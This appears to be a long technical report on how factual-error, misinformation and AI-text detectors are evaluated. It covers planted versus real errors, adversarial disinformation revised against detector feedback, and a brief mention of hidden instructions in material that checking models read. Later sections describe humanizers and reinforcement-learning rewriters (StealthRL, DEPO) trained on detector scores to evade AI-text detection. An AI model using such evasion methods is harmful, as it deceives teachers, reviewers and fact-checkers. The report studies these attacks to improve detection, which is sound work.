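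The detector trained on human labels helped improve a summariser. Goyal and Durrett used it to find unsupported words in XSum's reference summaries and trained a new summariser to ignore those words. Seven people then judged summaries of 50 articles. On average, the share of judgements rating a summary as factual rose from 37% to 47%. The detector's own scores also improved, but without the human judgements, that could have meant only that the summariser had learned to avoid whatever the detector flags.

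### Which errors the detectors miss

Goyal and Durrett's categories are broad, and a detector can do well on some intrinsic errors and badly on others. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) presents a benchmark with finer categories. In its example, an article reports that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak. A summary may get the action wrong (the FDA rejected the vaccine), the thing involved (it approved a COVID-19 vaccine) or the circumstances (it approved the vaccine in 2014). It may also put events in the wrong order, use "they" without making clear who is meant, add something from outside the article, or be too ungrammatical to check.

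Three people judged each sentence of 2,250 summaries by nine summarisers. At least one error appeared in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail ones. The most common errors on XSum were information that was not in the article and wrong entities. On CNN/DailyMail they were wrong entities and unclear or mistaken references, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

Pagnoni and colleagues then measured how well automatic scores agreed with the human judgements. They had to correct for differences between summarisers, because some make many more errors than others. Without that correction, a score could correlate with human judgements across the whole collection just by detecting a bad summariser's style, even if it could not tell that summariser's good summaries from its bad ones. One score, FEQA, behaved much like this, tracking human judgements across the whole collection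 but hardly at all within the output of any one summariser.

After the correction, FactCC's correlation with human judgements was 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail, whose articles were used to create its planted errors, and 0.07 on XSum. The gap in rank correlation was smaller (0.33 against 0.25). Even the CNN/DailyMail correlations are weak for a detector meant to judge individual summaries.

FactCC was best at detecting wrong actions, entities and circumstances, and almost useless on errors that involve links between sentences, including mistaken references. It had trained on swapped pronouns, but the script that swapped them produced errors unlike real ones. One training example changes "his estranged wife" to "your estranged wife", which sounds wrong in a news report. When a summariser mistakenly writes "he" after a sentence about someone else, the new sentence sounds fine by itself. FactCC also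 checks each summary sentence without the previous one. Planted and real errors in the same category can therefore test different skills.

FactCC and DAE also did better on CNN/DailyMail summaries from older models than on those from models with extensive pretraining, such as BART. Pagnoni and colleagues concluded that the planted errors most resembled the older models' mistakes. This fits FactCC's history, since its rules imitated the mistakes of summarisers in 2019, before summarisers changed.

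### Newer summarisers change the ranking

Real errors go out of date too. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the summariser. The oldest summaries come from models that predate the Transformer, the design behind BERT and later language models. The middle group comes from early Transformer models, and the newest from BART and two similar models, PEGASUS and T5.

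The table shows the balanced accuracy of five trained detectors on CNN/DailyMail. QAFactEval and QuestEval generate questions and compare the answers found in the summary with those found in the article. The two SummaC detectors test whether sentences in the article imply those in the summary.

| Detector | Oldest summarisers | Early Transformers | Newest summarisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
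| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

The five detectors scored about 10 percentage points lower, on average, on the newest group of summarisers than on the oldest. QAFactEval fell from first place to fourth, and QuestEval rose from last to second. An ordinary benchmark's overall score would have hidden these changes, because about 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries came from the oldest group. A developer relying on that score would mostly have been choosing the detector best at catching mistakes that newer summarisers no longer made.

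The new ranking isn't firm either. The table uses thresholds tuned separately for each dataset and each group of summarisers. When Tang and colleagues gave each detector a single threshold for the newest summarisers, QuestEval came first of the five and SummaC-Conv last, although QuestEval's lead over the other trained detectors was not statistically significant. On XSum, most of the trained detectors did slightly better on the newest group of summarisers than on the oldest, and there was no general decline with newer summarisers.

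Tang and colleagues also tested ChatGPT as a fact-checker, with four prompts. When they asked it directly whether a summary was consistent, its balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail fell from 74% on the oldest summarisers to 66% on the newest. When they asked for a score out of 100, it fell from 71% to 48%. Nobody had trained ChatGPT on FactCC's swaps for this task, so a bias towards detecting swapped names can't explain the fall. Tang and colleagues attribute the general pattern to newer summarisers making subtler mistakes than old ones, which made obvious mistakes such as repetition. Language models have improved greatly since, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current fact-checkers.

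Measuring recall on each type of error and reweighting the results to match the mix in use may not correct for a test set with the wrong mix, because recall on a single type can change from one dataset to another. In AggreFact, when a summary contained an invented name or noun phrase, QAFactEval flagged it 79% of the time on CNN/DailyMail but 55% of the time on XSum. SummaC-ZS dropped from 82% to 49%, while ChatGPT with the direct question rose from 63% to 74%.

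The other difficulty is that people disagree about how common each type of error is. FRANK and an earlier dataset covered the same set of XSum summaries but had very different proportions of error types, partly because the two teams had defined the categories differently. People sometimes disagreed about whether there was an error at all. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries with opposite labels in different datasets, and had to settle each one themselves.

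### Synthetic errors that do transfer

Synthetic errors can be useful training data, even though swaps failed. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 in a structured procedure to write errors that were meant to be realistic and difficult. These examples taught a detector to check every fact in a claim and to recognise when the support for a claim is spread over several sentences. FactCC's program, by contrast, built each claim from a single sentence of the article, so the evidence was always in that sentence.

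The resulting detector is small for a language model, with 770 million parameters, but it matched GPT-4's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact at about one four-hundredth of the cost. This benchmark combines datasets from recent work on checking claims and AI output against documents. A later commercial version improved on this result, with an accuracy of 77.4% on the same benchmark according to Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* page, ahead of many larger models.

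*MiniCheck* is consistent with Goyal and Durrett's finding that a detector can score 95% on its own kind of synthetic error and fail on real ones. It is evidence that a developer can train on synthetic errors and do well on a benchmark assembled from other people's data. Both studies used synthetic errors for training, and in both the informative test used material from elsewhere. Realism alone cannot explain *MiniCheck*'s success, since Goyal and Durrett's paraphrases were supposed to be realistic too. *MiniCheck*'s errors were harder, and GPT-4 was a much stronger model than the 2020 paraphraser.

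For current language models, the closest comparison of planted and real errors is in Mahmud's chip designs, where the gap in recall was about 4 percentage points, far smaller than the 42 to 45 points on XSum. But a bug in a chip design has a precise definition, unlike an error in news, and this may help the reviewers, so we can't safely assume that the gap in news has shrunk as much.

### When the author wants the error to pass

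Someone spreading disinformation is trying to get a false claim past fact-checkers, unlike a summariser that invents a press conference. There may also be no source article to compare the claim with, in which case the detector has to judge it from its wording, the way it spreads or evidence found elsewhere. Recognising that an AI wrote the text isn't enough to show that the claim is false, since AI models also write true articles and people write false ones.

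*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), sorts attacks on misinformation detectors by what they change. Some change the text, keeping its false meaning while altering the style, sentiment or signs of credibility that a detector may rely on. Others change the social setting, for example with fake accounts or misleading comments. A third group changes the evidence, by adding false documents to the collection that a fact-checking system searches or by making them rank higher in its results. Language models that do the checking can also follow instructions hidden in the material they read.

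An attack on the social setting can even use genuine material. The survey describes attacks that select real user comments and attach them to a news item to mislead a detector. Because the selection is adversarial, a test set of randomly chosen real comments would contain few such combinations, however large it was.

The survey also helps explain why looking up evidence is only a partial defence. A detector that relies on tone may flag a false story that sounds sensational but pass a calmer version. A detector that compares the story with reliable reports should be less sensitive to tone, because rewording the story doesn't make its claim true. But its accuracy depends on which reports it finds, and the adversary can try to influence those.

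Even disinformation written without any feedback from a detector can be hard to detect. *Breaking Bad* tested existing detection methods on COVID-19 misinformation from Gab AI, a service with minimal content moderation. The researchers scripted the posts using two prompting strategies. Detectors given only an instruction consistently failed to identify the misinformation, but they did significantly better when the researchers added carefully chosen examples and had the model reason step by step. This improvement doesn't show how well the same examples would work on posts from another source, or on posts that someone had revised after seeing the detector's verdicts.

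Feedback makes the adversary's task easier. In one experiment, a language model turned real, current news into fake news and repeatedly revised it using written comments from the detector, which was based on GPT-4o and could search for related reports. The revisions lowered the detector's AUROC by 17.5 percentage points. This attacker was better informed than most real ones, who may learn only whether a post stayed up. But a real attacker may have more time and be able to run a similar detector privately.

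Developers can use the same process to train a detector. *RADAR* (2026) pairs a generator, which plants factual changes in text, with a small detector that retrieves evidence. After each attempt, the generator gets a written critique explaining which passages look suspicious and why, since a score alone would show only that the attempt had failed. The generator then revises the text, and the revised versions become new training examples for the detector, which is small so that it can be retrained after every round. The detector generally improved between rounds, which suggests that at least some of the weaknesses an adaptive adversary exploits can be fixed.

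How much recall such retraining recovers depends on which texts the tester uses afterwards. Suppose a detector's recall is 90% on the original fake stories and 50% on revised ones. After retraining on the revised stories, it catches 85% of other stories from the same round of revision. The adversary then revises again using feedback from the retrained detector, and recall drops to 60%. The operator can expect recall of about 85% if the adversary has stopped adapting, but 60% is the better estimate if the adversary continues, and only until the next revision. For related reasons, Wei, Hu and colleagues call for evaluation that goes beyond static detection accuracy and takes budgets into account. Budgets matter because the threat depends on whether an adversary can carry out two rounds of revision or two hundred.

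## AI-text detectors on assisted and imitated writing

The easiest way to test an AI-text detector is to ask a language model for essays on set topics and mix them with essays that people wrote before such models existed. But *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to change the user's own text. Some detectors that catch nearly every fully generated essay miss most human drafts that a model has rewritten.

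### What the detectors measure

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The simplest detectors run a text through a language model and measure how well the model predicts it. After "The kettle is on the", a model might give "stove" a probability of 0.4 and "piano" a probability of 0.001. The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is 0.9 for "stove" and 6.9 for "piano". The average surprise over a text of L words is its log-perplexity:

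log PPL = −(1/L) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_L)],

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to word i after reading the words before it. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models favour words that they, and other models like them, consider likely.

An unusual prompt can defeat detection by perplexity. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector that sees only the answer assigns a very low probability to "capybara" and "astrophysicist" appearing in the same sentence, so the text's perplexity was well above the average for human writing.

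Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by using two closely related language models. It divides the surprise of the actual words by the surprise to be expected if a model had written the passage:

B = log PPL ÷ log X-PPL.

X-PPL is the cross-perplexity. At each point in the text, one model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and Binoculars averages the other model's surprise over those words, weighted by those probabilities. Both numbers tend to be high in a strange passage, so their ratio is less sensitive to the topic. Low scores indicate AI text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as AI text.

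FastDetectGPT compares a text's probability with that of alternatives sampled from a language model. It assumes that AI text is more probable than similar wordings, which *SPADE* (2026) describes as lying on a local maximum of the probability curve.

Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing, and the patterns they learn may not hold on other data. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, trained a BERT classifier on RAID, a large collection of human and AI texts. On test texts from RAID, it caught 99% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 12% of the human ones. On academic abstracts from another dataset, it still caught 99% of the AI abstracts but wrongly flagged 46% of the human ones.

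Human writing can also be predictable. Binoculars gives the US Constitution a score of 0.76, deep in the AI range, because language models have largely memorised it. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), two simple detectors that rely on word probabilities flagged more than 99% of academic texts by non-native English writers. Binoculars also uses word probabilities, but it correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website for learners of English. Still, the errors on the Constitution and the academic texts show that these detectors measure whether a model could easily have produced a text, which is only indirect evidence of who wrote it.

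All these methods are well suited to telling human writing from plainly prompted AI text. With a short prompt, the model chooses nearly all the facts, their order and the wording, so its habits run through the whole text. Developers can also generate such text cheaply in large amounts to train classifiers. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all of 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. (With no errors in 200 texts, the true error rate could still be up to about 1.5%.) Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. They said they had tested AI text from normal use, not attempts to fool the detector, but normal use also includes editing.

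### Human drafts that a model rewrites

FastDetectGPT's fall in recall from 91% to 31%, mentioned earlier, comes from Perrone and Romano's ARB dataset. They started with 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words, divided equally between news articles, stories and web pages. Four language models then each produced three further texts for every original:

- a new text on the same topic, written without seeing the original
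- a rewrite of the human original
- a rewrite of the model's own new text

The prompts for both kinds of rewrite asked the model to keep the meaning and change the wording where possible. None of the prompts mentioned detectors. Perrone and Romano compared each set of AI-written or rewritten texts with the same human originals and measured recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | New AI text | AI text rewritten by the same model | Human text rewritten by a model |
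|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| FastDetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |
| RoBERTa-Defense | 1.9% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| BERT-Defense | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

This RADAR is a classifier trained to withstand paraphrasing and is unrelated to the disinformation system of the same name. The last two detectors, both older trained classifiers, failed even on new AI text. BERT-Defense had an AUROC of 0.21 on that text, which means it usually rated human text as more likely to be AI-written than the AI text.

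The rewrites of AI text serve as a control. If rewriting itself hid the signs of AI authorship, Binoculars should have done badly on both kinds of rewrite, but it lost 10 percentage points on rewritten AI text and 78 on rewritten human text. Length doesn't explain the difference either, because the rewritten AI texts were the shortest, averaging 210 words to the rewritten human texts' 227.

A likely explanation is a version of the capybara problem. A model that rewrites a human draft has to keep the author's facts, names and order of ideas, many of which it would not have chosen. The detector has access to neither the draft nor the instruction, so the author's choices make the text look less like a model's work. Binoculars was designed to correct for surprising content, but if this explanation is right, the correction isn't strong enough here.

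The control is inconclusive because the models changed human drafts more than their own. The average edit distance was 0.60 for human drafts and 0.35 for AI drafts (0 means no change). Perrone and Romano therefore don't attribute the whole gap to who wrote the draft. The difference in editing could bias the comparison in either direction. Heavier editing replaces more of the human's words with the model's, which should make a human draft easier to detect. But heavier editing of the AI drafts might have removed more of the patterns that detectors recognise and brought the two results closer together.

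All four models were also small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Larger models may be harder to detect even without rewriting. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, trained simple classifiers on 14 measures of style, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The classifiers were 98% to 99% accurate on text from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but 79% on text from GPT-OSS 120B. ARB's figures are good evidence that recall on new AI text poorly predicts recall on rewritten drafts, but weaker evidence of how much recall an operator would lose with the models people mostly use.

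Shan and colleagues also found that AI editing leaves different signs in text from AI writing. The AI-written texts in their study had a much more varied vocabulary than human ones and used words more evenly. When models edited human texts, vocabulary became only slightly more varied and word use a little less even. The largest effect of editing was a drop in the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, which had helped little in recognising fully AI-written text. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 at separating human from AI-written text and 0.80 at separating human from AI-edited text. A detector trained to recognise AI writing may therefore need different features, not just a lower threshold, to recognise AI editing.

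Detectors trained on edited text do much better. Thai and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes Pangram, trained EditLens to estimate how much a model has changed a human text. For training, they had language models edit human texts and measured how much each text changed. In an independent comparison in *SnapJudge* (2026), a version of EditLens caught 59% of the AI-edited passages in EditLens's own test set, while FastDetectGPT caught 2.5% and Binoculars 0.9%. It also caught 71% of polished passages from another dataset, so its success wasn't limited to its own data. On a third dataset, it caught 65% of passages with major polishing and 13% of those with minor polishing.

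### People writing with a model

In ARB, a model rewrites a whole text in one go. Writers can also ask for a sentence, delete half of it, and later have the model revise a paragraph that contains the other half. Dycke and colleagues captured this kind of writing in AITDNA, a dataset of the logged sessions with 99 people mentioned earlier. In the editor, a model could continue the text or revise a selected passage, and the writers could accept or reject each suggestion. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and three open models.

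Because the logs record where every word came from, Dycke and colleagues could calculate the share of AI words in each text and count the boundaries, the points where human and AI writing meet. They compared AITDNA with five existing datasets, four of which are synthetic. The fifth, CoAuthor, also records real people, but its writers could only ask a single model to continue their text.

| Dataset | How the human and AI text came together | AI share | Boundaries per text |
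|---|---|---|---|
| AITDNA | Logged writing with five models | 51% | 23 |
| CoAuthor | Logged writing with one model | 24% | 20 |
| SenDetEx | AI passages inserted into human text | 31% | 14 |
| BD | AI passages inserted into human text | 66% | 3 |
| Mixset | A model rewrites or polishes human text | 65% | 32 |
| DetectRL | A model polishes human text | 64% | 50 |

None of the synthetic datasets matches AITDNA on both measures. In BD, human and AI writing alternate in a few long blocks, while in DetectRL they alternate about twice as often as in AITDNA. The 95 AITDNA texts that people wrote without AI may explain part of the difference in AI share, since they would lower AITDNA's average. AITDNA is also only one sample of real writing. Its editor lacked the kind of chat window most people use, and it excludes texts in which a writer pasted more than 60 characters from elsewhere.

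The researchers then ran ten detectors on AITDNA, counting a text as AI-generated if the model wrote at least half its words. Seven of the eight open detectors wrongly flagged at least 96% of the texts below that threshold, and the eighth flagged 60%. GPTZero flagged 11.5% and Pangram 15.5%.

For some of the open detectors, the main fault was the threshold. One that scores texts by the probability of their words flagged every text, yet it had an AUROC of 0.82, so its scores did contain useful information. An operator with some labelled texts of the right kind could have set a better threshold. FastDetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than chance, and no threshold would have made it useful. (It used an older and smaller scoring model than in ARB, so the two results aren't directly comparable.)

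The false positives of GPTZero and Pangram need a different explanation. Both detectors can return "Mixed", which Dycke and colleagues counted as AI. If a model wrote 40% of a text and Pangram labels it "Mixed", the label is correct but counts as a false positive.

### What should count as AI text

A detector's score on assisted writing depends on what the operator wants to find. Dycke and colleagues showed this by relabelling the same texts. They first labelled a sentence as AI if at least half its words came from the model. GPTZero then had an F1 score, which combines recall and precision in a number between 0 and 1, of 0.87, and Pangram had 0.85. They next applied a policy that allows people to polish their language with AI, so an AI sentence counted only if the writer had asked for something other than polishing. F1 fell to about 0.25 for both detectors, and their false-positive rates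 rose to 54% and 60%, because many of the AI sentences they flagged were now acceptable.

Some datasets don't state what they count as AI text. In the parts of DetectRL and Mixset that Dycke and colleagues examined, every document is labeled "AI", although some contain no AI-generated words. Varying the minimum AI share for that label between 10% and 50% changes the F1 of the word-probability detector by at least 0.07 on every dataset, and by as much as 0.8 on SenDetEx.

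Thai and colleagues tested detectors on a mixture of human, AI-edited and fully AI-written texts under two definitions, choosing a separate threshold for each.

| Detector | Accuracy if any AI use counts | Accuracy if only full AI authorship counts |
|---|---|---|
| FastDetectGPT | 69.1% | 90.6% |
| Pangram | 80.7% | 92.3% |
| EditLens | 94.0% | 94.3% |

About two-thirds of the texts involved AI, so FastDetectGPT's 69% is hardly better than flagging everything. Under the other definition, it is a good detector. (Binoculars scored 69% and 31%, which is what a detector would get by flagging every text under both definitions.)

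The choice of definition can reverse which detector is better. On ARB's rewritten human texts, FastDetectGPT flags 31% and Binoculars flags 15%. If a university forbids students to have a model rewrite their drafts, these figures are recall and FastDetectGPT is better, but if the university allows it, they are false-positive rates and Binoculars is better because it wrongly flags about half as many students. The two detectors are about equally good on fully AI-written text.

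Peer review raises the same problem. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram identified 98.3% of fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the purely human ones. But it labelled 3.1% of human reviews that a model had polished as "AI" rather than "Mixed", and GPTZero did the same for 3.4%. If a conference that allows polishing received 100 fully AI-generated reviews, 500 polished ones and 400 purely human ones, Pangram would correctly flag about 98 reviews and wrongly flag about 16 that followed the rules. Roughly one flag in seven would be false, although a test without polished reviews would have led the conference to expect none.

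One response is to replace the choice between human and AI with several categories. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, use four:

- **Human:** a person wrote everything.
- **Low AI involvement:** a model corrected or polished the wording.
- **High AI involvement:** a model reorganised a person's draft but kept its facts.
- **Fully AI:** a person supplied only a topic or direction.

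These categories separate who supplied the content from who chose the wording. They also match many policies better than a single label does, although someone still has to decide which categories are acceptable. A text can contain more than one kind of AI use. *MixDetect* (2026) criticizes many detectors of edited text for giving only one label or score for the whole text, which can't show how much AI was involved in each part.

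Detectors' scores on plainly prompted text and on assisted writing therefore differ partly because people disagree about what detectors should catch, and how much this matters depends on the operator's policy. A university that permits polishing should disregard most of the polished drafts its detector misses and worry about the ones it flags. If a university forbids all AI use, almost the whole gap consists of detection failures.

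### AI text in someone else's style

Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoided this disagreement in a test it published in July 2026, because models wrote all the AI passages in full. It tested the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. For human writing, it collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022 and so before ChatGPT.

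For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five of the author's passages and wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject of the model's choice. Epoch AI then gave the same model a basic prompt for a piece on that subject, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", with no samples to imitate. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted passages on matching subjects, so a difference in subject can't explain a difference in detection. Epoch AI also removed titles and headings, which might have helped identify the AI passages.

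| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plainly prompted passages missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations missed: fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed: blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed: science | 25% | 24% | 29% |

In Epoch AI's test, all three detectors were nearly perfect on text from plain prompts. They did worse on imitations, and Originality.ai missed many more blog posts than the other two. It was also the only one to flag human writing, mostly fiction. The detectors still caught more than 80% of imitations, a far smaller drop than Binoculars and FastDetectGPT showed on rewritten human drafts. Detection may have been easier in Epoch AI's test because the models chose the content as well as the words, but the detectors were also different.

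Epoch AI counted "Mixed" verdicts as misses because no passage was partly written by a human. Counting them as detections lowers Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Originality.ai has no such verdict. The lower rates are more relevant to a teacher who follows up every "Mixed" result than to one who acts only on a clear "AI" verdict.

The most striking results come from small samples. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations, but that is 16 of 33 passages, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 65%. This was also Pangram's highest miss rate across nine combinations of model and genre, and the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. Gemini was not the hardest model for every detector, since Originality.ai missed more of GPT-5.5's scientific imitations (39%) than of Gemini's (27%). The finding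 that scientific imitations are hardest to detect is more reliable because it draws on 99 passages and holds for all three detectors.

An earlier test of style was more reassuring. Hans and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model to write like the astronomer Carl Sagan, like a pirate, or without sounding robotic. The pirate voice lowered Binoculars' recall the most, but only by one percentage point. The two studies differ too much to show that detectors have become worse at recognising imitation. But five samples of a real author's work give a model much more to copy than a caricature like the pirate voice does. A claim that a detector is robust to changes of style can therefore mean very different things depending on which styles the tester tried.

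Epoch AI's imitations are scripted cases, even though imitation is an obvious way to try to evade a detector. Epoch AI used the same prompt for all of them and gave the models no feedback from a detector, so the miss rates don't cover writers who first check their drafts with a detector.

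## AI-text detectors against rewriting tuned to evade them

The simplest way to disguise AI text by rewriting it is to run it through an ordinary paraphraser, which requires no knowledge of the detector. Companies also sell "humanizers", rewriting tools designed to evade detection. An attacker who can see a detector's scores can use them to train a rewriting model, and one with a copy of the detector can also exploit its inner workings. Testing one detector against several of these attacks helps separate the effect of rewriting in general from the effect of tuning the rewriting against that detector.

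### Fixed paraphrasers

*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested how well detectors tell AI sentences from human ones, before and after a language model had paraphrased the AI sentences three times. RADAR, the classifier trained to withstand paraphrasing, had an AUROC of 0.910 before and 0.909 after, but at a strict threshold of 1% FPR it caught only 14% of the AI sentences even before paraphrasing. FastDetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.606. Binoculars scored 0.457 both times, slightly worse than chance, so its unchanged score doesn't show robustness.

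In *DetectRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used longer texts in eight languages and four kinds of fixed paraphrasing. They report F1 at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over the human and AI classes, so a detector that flags nothing still scores about 33%. The recall figures in the table are converted from F1, assuming that half the texts are human and the false-positive rate stays at 1%.

| Detector | F1 before | F1 after paraphrasing | Approximate recall before | Approximate recall after |
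|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa classifier | 99.5% | 64.1% | 100% | 36% |
| mDeBERTa classifier | 99.5% | 63.9% | 100% | 36% |
| Binoculars | 59.8% | 41.1% | 30% | 8% |
| FastDetectGPT | 42.4% | 36.7% | 9% | 3% |

A detector that withstands one fixed attack can still fail against another. The two trained classifiers' performance barely dropped when Wu and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced individual characters, with F1 scores of 96% and 98%. But the classifiers lost almost two-thirds of their recall to paraphrasers that used no information about them.

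### Humanizers and policy caps

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) provides the best evidence that a commercial detector can catch AI text rewritten to evade detection. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages in six genres, from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four language models write matching ones. They then tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older open classifier based on RoBERTa. When they ran AI passages through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer, Pangram still missed few, while GPTZero and Originality.ai were susceptible.

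It isn't clear whether an off-the-shelf humanizer counts as an adaptive adversary. Its makers have an obvious reason to test its output against well-known detectors, and if they do, their customers benefit from that feedback without seeing a score. But the tool is adaptive only towards the detector versions its makers tested against. For any other detector, it is a fixed paraphraser. Pangram may have done well because it recognises humanized text better than its rivals, or because StealthGPT's makers had tuned their tool against those rivals.

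Jabarian and Imas also propose comparing detectors under a policy cap, a limit on the false-positive rate. This works like TPR at 1% FPR, except that the operator sets the limit according to how much harm a false accusation would do. An operator who worries more about missed AI text can cap the miss rate instead. Only Pangram met a 0.5% cap on false positives without losing much of its ability to detect AI text.

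A 0.5% cap on the false-positive rate allows about 10 false accusations among the 1,992 human passages. The cap is harder to verify within a single genre. The sample contains only 100 human restaurant reviews, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. The best threshold can also vary by genre. For Originality.ai it ranged from 0.003 on novels to 0.72 on résumés, so an operator who uses one threshold on mixed material may get worse results. Pangram was less sensitive to the threshold and made almost no errors on medium and long passages, even at thresholds that Jabarian and Imas had not fitted to the data.

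An attacker who rewrites AI text can lower a detector's recall but cannot push its false-positive rate above the cap, because that rate depends only on human text. The operator needs to measure recall at that cap separately for each kind of attack.

### Attackers who train on a detector's scores

In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to rewrite AI text. The training rewarded rewrites that two detectors, RoBERTa and FastDetectGPT, scored as human-written, with a smaller reward for keeping the meaning. The attacker could see the detectors' scores but not their inner workings. After training, the model rewrote each text once, without querying any detector.

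They tested it on 14,656 AI texts and used 15,310 human texts to set the thresholds. Two of the four detectors, a light version of Binoculars and the MAGE classifier (released with a benchmark of the same name), were not used in training. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Used in training? | Untouched AI text | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
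| RoBERTa | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| FastDetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| Mean | | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% |

The mean of 2.4% exaggerates StealthRL's effect, because three of the four detectors already missed most of the unaltered text. The comparison is clearest for MAGE. Plain paraphrasing lowered MAGE's recall by 12 percentage points, and StealthRL lowered it by a further 63, even though StealthRL had no access to MAGE's scores.

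Binoculars' AUROC fell from 0.705 to 0.055 on the rewritten texts. It still separated human texts from AI texts, but it usually scored the AI texts as more human. Ranganath and Ramesh describe this result as close to chance, although chance is an AUROC of 0.5. The rewrites were less predictable than human writing, with an average perplexity of 149, against 27 for the untouched texts. An operator could in principle flag texts that score as unusually human as well as those that score as artificial. That would probably catch StealthRL's current output, but it would use up some of the permitted false alarms, and an attacker could respond by training for scores in the middle.

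The attack also doesn't carry over to every detector. In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran StealthRL against RADAR. At its default threshold, RADAR flagged 99% of the rewrites but only 72% of the untouched texts, so the attack made AI text easier for RADAR to catch.

StealthRL also damages the text. Ranganath and Ramesh used a language model to estimate the probability that the original and the rewrite each imply the other. This probability averaged 0.97 for plain paraphrases and 0.32 for StealthRL. An AI judge gave StealthRL's rewrites 2.5 out of 5 for writing quality and 2.6 for similarity in meaning, compared with 3.8 and 4.1 for plain paraphrases. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the original describes a rower who finished 20th at the Olympics, a celebrity who congratulated her on winning gold, and her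 polite correction. StealthRL's version keeps the first sentence and drops the rest of the story.

### Evasion with a limit on lost meaning

Wang and colleagues tried to remove this weakness. Their rewriting model, DEPO, also learns from a detector's scores, but its training limits how far the rewrites may depart from the originals. They measured this with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts in context and gives 1 for identical texts. They required an average of at least 0.85, about what an ordinary paraphrase scores (0.854). The table shows the results against the MAGE detector, whose scores DEPO used in training. An AI judge produced the meaning ratings by reading 300 texts rewritten by each method.

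| AI text | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at default threshold | Meaning kept (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 92.2% | 99.3% | |
| Plain paraphrase | 72.4% | 97.0% | 4.96 |
| StealthRL rewrite | 21.1% | 97.9% | 2.94 |
| DEPO rewrite | 4.3% | 27.5% | 4.94 |

DEPO got nearly all its rewrites past the strict threshold and kept their meaning about as well as plain paraphrasing did, so rewriting can evade detection without ruining the text. Only DEPO had trained on MAGE's scores, so the result doesn't show that its method is better than StealthRL's at evading MAGE.

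StealthRL's success against MAGE depends heavily on the detection threshold. The attack had almost no effect at MAGE's default threshold, but it hid four texts in five at 1% FPR. The default threshold flags text more readily, so it must flag more than 1% of human texts. An operator who can't accept those extra false alarms is much more exposed to StealthRL than recall at the default threshold suggests.

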